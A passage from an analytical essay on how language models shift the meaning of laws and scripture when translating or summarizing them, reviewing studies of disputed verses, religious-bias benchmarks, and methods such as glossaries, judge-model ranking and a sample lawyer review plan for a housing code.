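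Results like these make official machine translation of laws tempting. Niklaus and colleagues note that Switzerland has traditionally relied on professionals who are both legal experts and skilled translators, which creates bottlenecks. But a ministry publishing machine translations would need to know how many provisions had a right or duty changed in translation, and an average quality score doesn't show that. Readers would also have good reason to treat a translation on a government website as the state's own account of its law, even with a disclaimer, so an error there could do more harm than the same error in a private chat.

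The Swiss material could supply the missing figure. Federal laws exist in German, French and Italian versions of equal authority, so a tester could use them like treaties with several authentic texts, after checking whether the model has memorized the translations.

### Texts and languages still to test

None of the studies described here had a current model summarize a constitution, statute or treaty and then compared the duties in the summary with those in the original. The only constitutional provision tested is the Philippine clause that makes marriage inviolable, which Johnson and colleagues tried on GPT-3. The outputs emphasized that marriage must be heterosexual, not that it is inviolable. The journal version of their paper doesn't include that test. The only statute summarized is the Australian firearms act, and the only treaty is the women's convention, again with GPT-3.

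The news studies could compare the direction of drift because they had sources from both sides, but none of the tests on legal texts used matched laws with opposing values. Cho and colleagues compared models with expert summarizers, but the experts wrote for a blog and followed their own rules about length and purpose.

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-generated text uses fewer words of obligation, such as "must", "should" and "have to", than human writing in every comparison. Those comparisons involved general text, whereas a model summarizing a law can take its verbs from the source. If models also use fewer of these words when summarizing laws, their summaries would tend to soften duties, consistently favouring whoever has to obey them.

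The languages tested are mostly European. Arabic appears only as a source language and Chinese only as a target. GPT-3 performed so badly with Lithuanian that the team relied mainly on English translations. In one output, Soviet deportations became "punishments of respect". Newer models handle many more languages well, but none of these studies tested a legal text in an African or South Asian language. Hundreds of millions of people in Africa and South Asia live under laws written in English or French that they may not read comfortably, so they have some of the strongest reasons to ask a model what the law says.

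## What tests on scripture have found

Scripture is better suited to these tests than most statutes because readers have argued for centuries over certain single words, and each side has its own published translations. The word a model picks therefore shows which side's reading it matches. Isaiah 7:14 and Qur'an 4:34 are two well-known cases.

### "Virgin" or "young woman"

In Isaiah 7:14, the prophet tells King Ahaz of Judah that a woman will have a son, as a sign that God will soon destroy the king's enemies. The Hebrew word for her is *almah*, a young woman old enough to have children. The Septuagint, an ancient Greek translation by Jewish scholars, has *parthenos*, which normally means a virgin. The Gospel of Matthew quotes the Greek as a prophecy of the birth of Jesus, and most English Bibles have "virgin", while Jewish translations have "young woman". When the Revised Standard Version,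 a mainstream Protestant Bible, used "young woman" in 1952, many conservative Christians objected.

Most scholars now think *almah* describes a woman's age, not her sexual history. Gentry (2025), in *Does Isaiah Predict the Virgin Birth?*, rejects that consensus and argues that Isaiah directly predicted a virgin birth in the distant future. The verse is not a command, but how translators render *almah* affects whether readers find support for a Christian doctrine in the Hebrew Bible. A fair list of accepted readings would include both interpretations.

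Human translators have used other options besides these two. TIPs' *bear child / give birth*, a reference page for Bible translators, gives back-translations from several languages. The Kupsabiny translation, from Uganda, describes the mother as a woman no man has slept with. The Newari translation, from Nepal, says she has not yet married, which shifts the meaning from sexual history to marital status. The Hiligaynon translation, from the Philippines, calls her a young woman.

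The translation tests described below don't include Isaiah 7:14, so they don't show which word models prefer for *almah* there. A tester could easily find out by comparing a model's translations of all nine occurrences of the word in the Hebrew Bible. The King James Version has "virgin" in Isaiah but "maid" in Exodus 2:8, where the word describes Moses' sister. A model that made the same distinction would be following tradition more than a fixed sense of the Hebrew. The tester would also have to supply the Hebrew text, because "virgin" is the right translation of the Greek.

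### "Strike them"

Qur'an 4:34 is closer to a legal rule. It tells husbands how to respond if they fear their wives' *nushuz*, a word translators have rendered as disloyalty, rebellion or arrogance. The first two instructions are to admonish the wife and to stay out of her bed. The third is *idribuhunna*, from the verb *daraba*, which usually means to strike.

Abdullah Yusuf Ali's 1934 translation, one of the best known in English, has "beat them (lightly)". The brackets show that he added "lightly", which agrees with the limits many Sunni jurists place on the act. Some modernist and feminist interpreters reject any physical punishment. Laleh Bakhtiar's 2007 translation has "go away from them".

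In *Quranic text translation in the age of AI*, a study in the journal of Iraq's Babylon Center, Mohammed (2025) gave this verse to four AI systems.

| Version | Third instruction | Order of the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Yusuf Ali | "beat them (lightly)" | Added in brackets |
| Qwen2.5-Max | "strike them" | Added without brackets |
| QuillBot | "strike them" | None |
| DeepSeek | "strike them [lightly, as a last resort]" | Added, partly in brackets |
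| ChatGPT | "discipline them [lightly]" | Added, partly in brackets |

The Arabic joins the three steps with "and". Qwen's output has "then", which arguably allows a husband to strike only after the other two steps have failed. QuillBot's keeps "and", which sets no such condition. Mohammed criticizes QuillBot for omitting "lightly" but doesn't discuss the order, although a limit on when a husband may strike matters at least as much as a limit on how hard.

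QuillBot's version is the closest to the Arabic wording and also the harshest. DeepSeek's version includes two limits that are absent from the text but part of the mainstream legal reading, so the choice of reference determines whether DeepSeek has added them or QuillBot has omitted them. A tester would need a separate list of accepted readings for each school to report this properly.

None of the four outputs uses a non-violent reading such as "go away from them". But with only four outputs, the true rate of such readings from these systems could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). Most human translators also write "beat" or "strike", so a model that copied the majority would give the same translation as one with a patriarchal bias.

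### Ten passages from the Qur'an

The verse was one of ten passages in the study. Mohammed gave the same prompt to ChatGPT-4, Qwen2.5-Max, an early DeepSeek reasoning model and the paraphrasing tool QuillBot, asking for an English translation "preserving theological intent". Two scholars of Islamic studies separately looked for theological problems in the 40 outputs, then settled their disagreements through discussion.

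Mohammed concludes that the systems favored fluency over theological accuracy and introduced sectarian and gender bias. The paper's appendix prints every output, and several don't match the criticism. Mohammed says ChatGPT turned an embryo into a "clot of blood", but its output has "clinging clot", which is close to Yusuf Ali's "leech-like clot". Mohammed also says DeepSeek left out that God never tires of preserving the heavens and the earth, but its output includes this. Finally, Mohammed says all four systems ignored the exemptions in a verse on women's modesty, but they all list the husbands, fathers, sons and others to whom the rule doesn't apply.

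The appendix contains better evidence of sectarian differences than the examples Mohammed chose. Qur'an 5:6 describes how to wash before prayer. Sunni Muslims wash their feet, while Shia Muslims wipe them. Two accepted recitations of the Arabic differ here by a single vowel, and each fits one practice better. Mohammed calls QuillBot's output Sunni-centric because it has "wash your forearms", but the dispute is about feet. QuillBot, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all have "wash" for the feet, though DeepSeek and ChatGPT put the word in brackets. Qwen has "wipe over your heads and your feet", which matches Shia practice. The benchmark translation, by Yusuf Ali, has "(wash)", so it follows the Sunni reading too.

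Another passage, Qur'an 3:7, says that some verses are clear and others are ambiguous or allegorical. Readers have long disagreed about whether only God understands the second group or whether "those firm in knowledge" do too, a reading that is important in Shia thought. The answer depends on where the sentence ends, and the original Arabic has no full stop. All four outputs end the sentence after "Allah", which makes God the only one who knows. Each output is defensible, but together they give an effective number of readings of 1. Many published translations do the same, so without a human baseline this narrowing isn't evidence against the models in particular.

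### Why one famous translation is a poor benchmark

Mohammed also used BLEU to score every output against Yusuf Ali's translation and reports an average of 66.8, though the 40 published scores average 65.75. At least one score doesn't match its text, which is a more serious problem. ChatGPT's translation of the short chapter on God's unity (112:1–4) has a published score of 73.1, but the printed wording scores only about 12 with the standard settings of the software Mohammed used. The scores are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking the systems.

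Even a correct score would mean little, because it is lowered by mismatches that don't change the meaning, such as "God" and "begetteth" in Yusuf Ali where ChatGPT has "Allah" and "begets". The only difference in this chapter that bears on doctrine is the translation of *al-samad*, which is "the Eternal, Absolute" in Yusuf Ali and "the Eternal Refuge" in ChatGPT. Mohammed objects that "Refuge" reduces God's self-sufficiency to a function.

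But all four systems produced "Eternal Refuge", which is the wording of Saheeh International, a popular human translation from 1997. Much of the rest of the chapter also matches that version nearly word for word, so the systems probably reproduced a memorized translation. Mohammed has therefore recorded a difference between two human translations as a machine error.

Yusuf Ali's explanatory additions cause the same problem. In Qur'an 2:62, which promises a reward to righteous Jews, Christians and Sabians, he writes "those who follow the Jewish (Scriptures)". ChatGPT translates this as "those who were Jews", and Mohammed faults it for omitting the scriptures. The brackets show that Yusuf Ali added the word "Scriptures", which is not in the Arabic. Using his version as the standard penalizes a literal translation for leaving out his commentary, and would give full marks to a model that had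 memorized his text.

Soulhi (2026), in *Translation Challenges of the Qur'an and Opportunities of integrating AI Automation*, a paper in the journal QiST, gives examples of how far respected translators differ. The formula that opens nearly every chapter of the Qur'an appears in three forms:

- "In the name of Allah, the Most Beneficent, the Most Merciful"
- "In the name of Allāh, the Entirely Merciful, the Especially Merciful"
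- "In the name of Allah, the Kind, the Caring"

If the first translation is the benchmark, the other two have ROUGE-1 scores of 0.73 and 0.70. A version that ended "the Most Beneficent, the Least Merciful" would score 0.91. Two published translations would therefore rank below a clear error, only because of which translation the tester picked as the benchmark.

Soulhi tested no models but proposes a system that would combine a language model with classical commentaries, historical dictionaries and the views of different theological schools. That might help, but somebody would still have to choose between these sources. Soulhi, for example, prefers "condemned" to "those who have earned Your anger" in the Qur'an's first chapter, arguing that anger is a human emotion. That is a theological judgement, and a system built around it would pass it on to every reader.

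*The Accuracy of Chatgpt In Translating The Qur’an*, published by the University of Malaya, also used a single benchmark, Abdullah Basmeih's Malay translation. It compared two versions of ChatGPT, labeled 3.0 and 4.0 in the paper, on four short chapters totaling 18 verses. Version 4.0 conveyed the meaning more accurately, with clearer terms and sentence structure. Both versions lost some nuances, had an inconsistent style and tended to add or omit material.

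The choice of chapters limits what the result can show. They are among the shortest and most often recited in the Qur'an, which makes memorization likely, and they contain very few rules. A difference from Basmeih's translation could also be due to something Basmeih added. The study recommends using longer and more complex verses in future work.

### Drafting and checking Bible translations

Bible translators have begun to use models for first drafts, especially in languages without a complete Bible. *The privilege of first draft* describes how the team behind the drafting tool Scripture Forge used several reference translations to produce drafts of 1 Samuel and Psalms in Chadian Arabic. The drafts contained many errors in both interpretation and naturalness. The errors in interpretation are direct evidence of interpretive drift, but their number doesn't show that they favour a particular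 doctrine.

Lindsley's conference paper *Theological Bias in AI-Generated and AI-Checked Translations* (2025) sets out a more relevant comparison of how models differ in their translation choices and in their assessments of other translations. It covers models trained on data with a known lean, such as texts compiled by Jehovah's Witnesses, and models that developers have fine-tuned toward a theological position. The abstract gives no results.

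Jehovah's Witnesses are a practical concern because they publish in hundreds of languages, and in some of those languages their literature is a large part of the available training text. Their New World Translation has "the Word was a god" in John 1:1, where most Christian Bibles have "the Word was God". The wording affects whether the verse presents Jesus as fully divine.

Lindsley is right to include checking, because a checker can introduce a slant even if the draft has none. Suppose a draft has 20 doctrinal errors, ten toward the Witnesses' teaching and ten away from it. A checking model trained mostly on their literature might catch nine of the errors away from that teaching and only three of those toward it. The corrected draft would be more accurate but also more slanted, with eight errors left, seven of them toward the Witnesses' teaching.

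Measuring a lean in Bible translation requires knowing the range of human translations, which a new corpus makes much easier. *Targum* (Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl, 2026) releases the New Testament corpus that Rapacz had planned for his research on models' biases. It contains 651 texts in English, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Many are copies of the same edition, which leaves 334 unique translations, 194 of them in English.

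Using 194 translations would nearly remove the handicap a model faces when the baseline is the average of only three human versions. The factor of 2 for three translations would fall to 1.01 if all 194 were independent. The English versions aren't, since many revise the King James Version or one another, so the real factor would be somewhat higher.

*Targum* also shows why testers shouldn't rely on embeddings to find doctrinal differences. Two translations in the same language had a median letter-by-letter similarity of 0.53 but a mean embedding cosine similarity of 0.955. Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl observe that embeddings partly obscure differences that word choice reveals.

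The corpus doesn't yet label translations by religious tradition, although the team plans to add these labels. It also contains no translations by models. It covers only the New Testament, so a tester could use it for Matthew's quotation of Isaiah but not for Isaiah itself. Over half the texts are under copyright and available only on request.

Rapacz's project plan, *From Human Strategy to Algorithmic Bias*, proposes a way to use the corpus. It starts from an interlinear translation, which puts an English word under each Greek one and keeps the Greek order. Subtracting the interlinear text's embedding from a finished translation's embedding gives an "intervention vector", which is supposed to capture the translator's choices. If the vectors of Catholic and Protestant translations form separate clusters, a tester could see where a model's output falls. One weakness is that the interlinear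 translator also has to choose an English word for every disputed Greek one. If the interlinear text and the model's translation both use "virgin", the subtraction will hide that choice.

McGovern and colleagues warn that most human translations in the large multilingual Bible corpus they used were made from English versions rather than the ancient texts. A model that translated from Greek could therefore appear to have drifted from the human baseline only because the baseline was translated from English.

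### What models invent or answer

More research has examined what models say about religion than how they translate scripture. Studies of the first kind are often cited as evidence of theological bias, but they don't measure interpretive drift, because a model answering a question has no source text to preserve.

Elrod (2024), in *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs*, asked five models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Zephyr) to write five "missing" commandments to follow the Ten Commandments, and a fifth chapter for the Book of Jonah. Each model wrote one set of commandments at a temperature of 0 and one at 1, for 50 commandments in total. GPT-4 forbade people to despoil the earth, Claude forbade them to waste its resources, and several models called for kindness to strangers and the poor. Elrod concludes that the models have a progressive bias.

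The prompt could have produced much of this. It prohibited repeating any commandment in the Bible, which rules out most traditional subjects and leaves modern ones, such as pollution. It also called for commandments that fit the model's "own spiritual and moral principles". Some of the supposedly progressive themes are also biblical. GPT-4 justified its rule about strangers on the grounds that the Israelites had been strangers in Egypt, which is the reason Exodus gives for the same rule.

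Elrod chose the categories after reading the outputs and didn't ask any people to do the task. The published shares imply about eight mentions of environmental ethics in the 50 commandments, and a class of theology students might have written as many. A review by AI and Faith, an organisation concerned with religion and AI, adds that the analysis overlooks an apparent Christian bias in how the models treated texts that Jews also hold sacred.

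*AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study for the Bible Society, found a bias in a different direction. It examined how four Bible apps answered questions on which Christians disagree. There were six questions, three about biblical theology and three asking for explanations of specific verses, according to Church Times' *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026). Rees Green reports in *Chatbots have 'evangelical' bias, says Bible Society* that one question was about equality between men and women. The team also disguised its location to see whether the answers changed with the user's apparent country.

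The answers had a broadly conservative evangelical lean and a pastoral tone. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* describes the lean as closest to American evangelicalism and says the chatbots often presented it without mentioning other views. It counts five chatbots, including ChatGPT, while the published summary counts four apps. Six questions are enough to notice a pattern but too few to measure it. A Bible app's developers may also have instructed the model to write for an evangelical audience, in which case the lean would come from those instructions rather than the underlying model.

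The largest project is the AllFaith benchmark, which researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities released in May 2026. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) describes its first test. The team asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical and personal questions and recorded whether the answers mentioned religion. A survey of 1,125 Americans measured how often people expected religion to come up. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports the results.

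| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

The gap is large, but the columns aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of people's ratings and the second is a share of answers. If 59% of people expect religion in every answer about grief, a model designed to satisfy the majority would mention it every time, not 59% of the time. The same model would never mention religion in answers about ethics if 45% of people expected it in every one. The expectations are also those of Americans, who are more religious than people in many other rich countries.

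*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes a second test, in which researchers asked models about converting from one religion to another, then reversed the question and compared how positive the two answers were. One answer was persistently more positive than the other. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly every model leaned toward Catholicism and away from Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok had the strongest biases, and models from Anthropic and Meta had the weakest.

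The researchers chose not to judge whether these asymmetries are religious bias. Religions differ in how readily they accept converts and what they require of them, so equal encouragement would sometimes be misleading. Individual models also differ from the average. Axios lists the Baha'i faith among those that models favoured overall, but Baylor University reports that Grok leaned against it.

In one smaller project, G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation 1* (2026), seven AI platforms answered basic questions such as whether Jesus rose from the dead. Two nudged users toward Christianity, two nudged them away, and three gave pluralist answers. DeepSeek gave the most orthodox answers. Another smaller project, *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), scored 14 models on 120 scenarios and treated "tradition-flattening" as a separate kind of failure. The distinction is useful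 because an answer that favours no denomination can still misrepresent all of them by blurring their differences.

### Do these results conflict?

| Study | Task | Reported direction |
|---|---|---|
| Elrod | Invent commandments and a chapter | Progressive |
| Kurlberg and colleagues | Answer questions about the Bible | Conservative evangelical |
| *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* | Answer everyday ethical questions | Religion mostly absent |
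| *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* | Discuss conversion | Mostly toward Catholicism and away from Jehovah's Witnesses |

A single model could drift in all of these seemingly contradictory directions if it has no single theology and produces whatever is typical for each task. Evangelicals have written much of the popular Bible commentary available online in English, so a question about a verse may bring out their approach. Advice columns about grief often don't mention God. Someone asked to write a new commandment in the 2020s may well think of the environment.

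If the same explanation holds for translation, models should tend to reproduce the most widespread wording, whichever side it favours. All four outputs used "Eternal Refuge", which fits this prediction. Metzger and Phophichit also found that most models' Pali translations resembled Bhikkhu Bodhi's, which fits too but has another possible explanation. For Isaiah 7:14, the predicted wording is "virgin", so a model could look conservative when it translates this prophecy even if it looks progressive when it invents commandments.

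### How strong is the evidence on translation?

The evidence for a systematic religious lean in translation is weak. The Babylon Center study is the only one above that prints model translations of disputed verses, and it has one output from each of four systems for ten passages that the author picked. In the three sectarian or gender disputes described above, the translations lean toward traditional readings, except for Qwen's "wipe". There is also some evidence of a secular lean, such as a translation reported by Sayeedi and colleagues that changed "Christ" to "Jesus", but that was one sentence from outside scripture. Neither case included human translators given the same instructions.

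There is better evidence that models narrow a text by repeating one familiar reading. That can affect readers as much as a doctrinal lean, but the remedy is different. If models are repeating the most popular reading, the direction of drift should change with the passage. A researcher could test this with some verses whose most common English translation favours the traditional side and others where it favours the reformers. A model with a doctrinal lean would favour the same side in both groups.

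*IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge about Islam, has a question format that would suit this research. Some of its questions on Islamic law have four correct answers, one from each of four legal schools, and the model doesn't see which school each answer comes from. A translation version would use verses that the schools read differently. Experts would match each translation to a school without knowing which model wrote it. If a model favored no school, each school should get about 25 matches from 100 verses, and chance alone would rarely give any school more than 35. The researcher would then give the same verses to human translators, because a school that gets 40 matches from a model might also get 40 from people.

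## Reducing drift and deciding what a person should review

The easiest measure is to tell the model to preserve the meaning. This instruction is worth adding but isn't sufficient, since posts still shifted when Tsirtsis and colleagues included one. A list of things to keep may work better than a general request. Metzger told the models that translated Pali scripture to preserve names, numbers, lists, negation, doctrinal terms and who did what. An estimated 2.9% of the translations still had a major error, and without a comparison prompt we can't tell how many errors the list prevented. For a law, the list would include verbs of duty, conditions and exceptions. A low temperature is also easy to set, but it makes outputs more repeatable, which doesn't mean they are more faithful.

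### One instruction can create a lean

Instructions can also cause drift. The social media platform X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the model Grok to give background on a post. X has published the prompt, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run it themselves. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each. Every explanation had three bullet points, for a total of 1,170 claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled each claim's stance.

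When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported its stance and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated runs, the team estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38).

The prompt has four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the team removed each in turn. Only one significantly increased the lean: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for holding a view regardless of its popularity.) This guideline accounted for about 20 percentage points of the lean, and the remaining lean was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion or either side, and it includes an instruction to remain objective.

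The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and a single judge model labelled the claims. If that judge favoured one side, the error would affect the 24-point lean more than the 20-point change, because the same judge scored the claims with and without the guideline. Another model might respond differently to the same guideline, so the lean probably came from the combination of Grok and the guideline. Wachter and colleagues conclude that both the model and the platform's choices affect bias. Anyone who publishes summaries of laws should therefore test the exact prompt they will use, including lines that seem harmless, such as "focus on what matters to tenants", and retest it whenever a line changes.

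### Glossaries for key terms

A glossary sets one translation for each important term. *Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation from English into Mizo, a language of north-east India, shows which errors this could prevent. In 230 passages containing legal terms, the model kept an English word where the human translator had used a Mizo one in 50 passages, and did the reverse in 19. The most serious errors were in the five passages where it changed a term's meaning. For example, it translated "accused" as "pawikhawihtu", which means roughly "wrongdoer" and so implies guilt. A glossary could prevent all of these errors, but it would not help with the two passages where the model dropped text.

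For many languages, there is little existing material to build a glossary from. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes translation from Portuguese into an Amazonian language whose largest modern dictionary had a usable match for only one of 54 unresolved legal terms. Using a model about twice the size did not solve the problem. The paper recommends a glossary that the community controls and can revise. This is slow, but rushing is risky. The translators of the Treaty of Waitangi also had no ready equivalent for "sovereignty" and chose one overnight.

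Enforcing a glossary too strictly can make a translation worse. *It Takes Two* (2025) reports that translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian were better when a model could adapt glossary terms to their context than when it had to use them exactly. But a measure of general quality may not penalize synonyms, and in a statute a synonym for a defined term can suggest a different legal meaning. A reasonable compromise is to enforce the terms the law defines, treat the rest as advice, and have a program list every departure from the glossary.

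### Quoting, marking omissions and showing alternatives

A summary can quote the source's operative clauses, the ones that create duties and rights, and explain them in plain language alongside. Quoting keeps every "shall" and "unless" in those clauses, and a program can confirm that the quoted words match the source exactly. Quoting also makes the summary longer and harder to read. A translation can't quote in this way, but it can print the original beside each clause.

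Accurate quotations can still mislead if the summary leaves out a related clause, such as the police exemption in the New South Wales firearms act. A summary should therefore list the clauses it omits and mark those with exceptions. If the clauses are numbered, a program can check that each one appears in either the summary or the list. This check doesn't detect whether a summarized clause has lost its own exception, so it doesn't replace comparing the cells.

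When a clause has more than one accepted reading, a publisher can print several renderings with the reason for each. An edition of Qur'an 4:34 could give both "strike them" and "go away from them" and explain who reads the verse each way. The alternatives should come from the experts' list of accepted readings, because a model can produce a convincing reason for a reading that no school holds. Readers have less patience than scholars, so it makes sense to print alternatives only where the choice affects what someone must do or believe.

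The argument for these three measures is based more on reasoning than on experiments. Their advantage is that a reader or a program can detect what has changed.

### A second pass should flag changes, not rewrite the text

A second model, or the same one, can compare the finished text with the source, and many systems also have the model revise the text. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such revision on literary translation in seven language pairs. Professional translators assessed over a million words from four models. The table shows how the scores changed in one round of prompts, which repeated a simple request for a better translation up to four times.

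| Model | Overall quality | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

After revision, accuracy improved only for the model whose first drafts were the least accurate. Revision did better in a smaller test, where translators compared DeepSeek's drafts and revisions side by side. They preferred the revision's accuracy in 50% of cases and the draft's in 16%. Nearly all of that advantage came from Spanish, where they preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties. In German, they preferred it in 14 of 27.

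Revising without the source was riskier. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 3.8 points on a judge model's scale, despite an instruction not to change the meaning. When Qwen2.5-14B, a weak reviser, revised DeepSeek's translations, their overall score dropped from 85.7 to 75.9 in one step. Tan and colleagues found no sign that models concentrated their changes on the words they had generated with the least confidence, and concluded that revision is mostly polishing.

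Smoother prose isn't worth even a small loss of accuracy in a statute, though it may be in a novel. For normative texts, the second pass should therefore list suspected changes next to the source wording and leave the text unchanged until a person decides.

The length of the review list depends heavily on the checker. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), two Gemini models compared the Bangla and English versions of the same legal questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had translated. One model flagged a serious problem in 14.1% of the questions and the other in 1.7%. These rates don't show which model was right, so a publisher should test any checker on planted errors before relying on it.

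### Less distortion, less approval

Another option is to generate several versions and keep the least distorted. Röttger and colleagues tried this with political opinion paragraphs, after an instruction to preserve the writer's stance had made no significant difference. They trained one model to predict the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph. A second model used the writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The system wrote several candidates and picked the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions.

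This selection reduced the extra extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, or by about 55%. But the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because seeming extreme goes together with qualities that writers want. The selection also reduced AI's boost to writers' perceived confidence and clarity by about 27% each.

A company that sells a writing assistant may not accept that trade-off, but a ministry doesn't need its readers to enjoy a summary. The trade-off also means that a publisher shouldn't choose between versions by asking people which they like best. The method is also expensive. The two models learned from 10,008 paragraphs with 2.9 million ratings by ordinary readers, and a version for statutes would need many labels from lawyers.

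The study also casts doubt on casual human review. The team asked writers to edit each AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs. Warning a new group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited. These were paid volunteers with little at stake, and a lawyer checking a statute should be more careful. Even so, giving reviewers a specific task, such as filling in the six cells for each clause, is safer than asking them whether the text looks right.

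### Ranking passages by likely error

Careful review takes time, so a publisher with a large text needs to know where to start. Metzger tested several ways to rank Pali translations by risk without comparing them to a human translation. Metzger used Bhikkhu Sujato's published translation only afterwards, to help decide which of the ranked translations were wrong.

The simplest ranking uses the source alone and measures how unusual each passage is:

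novelty = [z(rare words) + z(rare letter sequences) − z(stock formulas) − z(similarity to the closest passages)] / 4

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A publisher can calculate this before translating anything. Reading the most unusual 20% of the collection would catch an estimated 48.7% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random choice. A better score combined novelty (weight 0.7) with the distance between a translation's embedding and the average embedding of two other models' translations (weight 0.3). That raised the estimate to 60.6%, although only 8.9% of the translations selected for review would have a major error.

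Judge models did much better. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received the Pali and the translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. A reviewer would then start with the translations that had the lowest average scores. Metzger also tried a weaker panel of Kimi K2.6 and the three models that had produced the translations, with no model scoring its own work. The table shows the share of major errors in the 3,000-translation sample caught using each ranking.

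| Share of translations reviewed | Stronger judges | Weaker judges | Novelty and distance from other translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 61% | 47% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% | 71% |

With the stronger judges, a reviewer who read 5% would still catch 59%. These shares come from a sample weighted toward risky translations. For the score in the last column, the estimate at 20% drops from 71% in that sample to 60.6% in the whole collection.

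This test is also partly circular, because the three stronger judges gave the first scores and later helped decide which translations contained major errors, using Sujato's version as a reference. Metzger's labels for 500 translations are a more independent test, and by those labels the riskiest 10% contained only 47% of the major errors.

Much of that drop was unavoidable, because 91 of the 500 translations had major errors and a reviewer who read only 50 translations could catch at most 55% of the 91. Of the 50, 43 had a major error. AUROC, which measures the ranking as a whole, allows a fairer comparison. It fell from 0.970 with the panel's labels to 0.924 with Metzger's for the stronger judges, and from 0.885 to 0.789 for the weaker ones.

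The gap in performance between the two panels is the biggest practical problem. A publisher who translates with the best model has no stronger model to judge the result, so they should expect results closer to the weaker panel's.

A translation with a low-risk score can still contain major errors. Metzger first ranked the translations by a rough mix of novelty and two embedding distances, and the 20% ranked safest still contained an estimated 12% of the major errors. The judges' ranking is better, but it also missed some major errors, so a reviewer needs to read a random sample of the translations ranked low-risk.

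The ranking also finds errors but does not detect a consistent preference for one school of interpretation. A model that follows the same school on every disputed passage could score very well, because each translation is defensible. Novelty may work less well for laws than for scripture, because a mostly standard clause can contain one unusual exception.

### A review plan for a 200-clause code

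All numbers in this example are illustrative. A ministry has a model translate a housing code of 200 clauses. The ministry keeps the prompt and model version constant, supplies a glossary of defined terms, and uses a program to check that no clause, number or cross-reference is missing. A stronger judge model then scores every translated clause against the source, and a bilingual lawyer compares some clauses with the source, cell by cell. Each clause belongs to the first row that fits it.

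| Type of clause | Number | Lawyer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties, bans, evictions and other losses of rights | 30 | All |
| Definitions, exceptions and clauses that others depend on | 25 | All |
| Clauses with more than one accepted reading | 10 | All |
| The lowest judge scores among the rest | 15 | All |
| Everything else | 120 | 40 at random |

The lawyer therefore reads 120 clauses. To test the review, the ministry also mixes in ten copies with planted errors and removes them afterwards. Reviewing all 130 items takes 32.5 hours at 15 minutes each.

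Mistakes in the first four rows don't stop publication by themselves, because the lawyer corrects them. If the same mistake turns up twice, such as "should" for "must", someone searches the whole code for it. Publication stops in any of these cases:

- The random sample contains a serious change, meaning a different deontic force, a lost condition or exception, or a reading outside the accepted ones. One in 40 suggests about three in the 120, so the lawyer reads the other 80 clauses too.
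- The lawyer misses more than one of the ten planted errors. A second lawyer then repeats the review.
- The serious changes mostly favour one side, since the unread clauses probably lean the same way.

Suppose the lawyer finds ten serious changes and nine of them favour landlords. If each change were equally likely to favour landlords or tenants, nine or more would favour landlords about 1% of the time. But if all ten changes soften duties, and 80% of the duties in the code fall on landlords, a model that softened duties at random would favour landlords in nine or more changes 38% of the time. Tenants lose protection either way, so the ministry should stop in both cases. The calculation helps it decide whether to look for a bias toward landlords or a general tendency to weaken duties.

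A document can contain serious changes even if a sample of its clauses has none. If the lawyer finds no serious change in the 40 clauses, the ministry can be 95% confident only that no more than seven of the 80 unread clauses have one. Reading those 80 would take another 20 hours, which is worthwhile for a law that people will rely on for years. Sampling makes more sense for a collection of 20,000 clauses, where a random sample of 300 with no serious changes would put the overall rate below about 1%, which could still mean 200 clauses.

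## How small shifts accumulate, and what they mean for value pluralism

A ministry can check its translation of a housing code before publishing it, but it can't control what happens to the text afterwards. A tenants' group may have a model summarize the translation, a journalist may have another model shorten the summary, and a reader may ask a third to explain the article. Each pass can add drift, and the later models work without the original code.

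### Two telephone games

Two studies tested the effects of repeated passes using versions of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line. Both used old, mostly small models.

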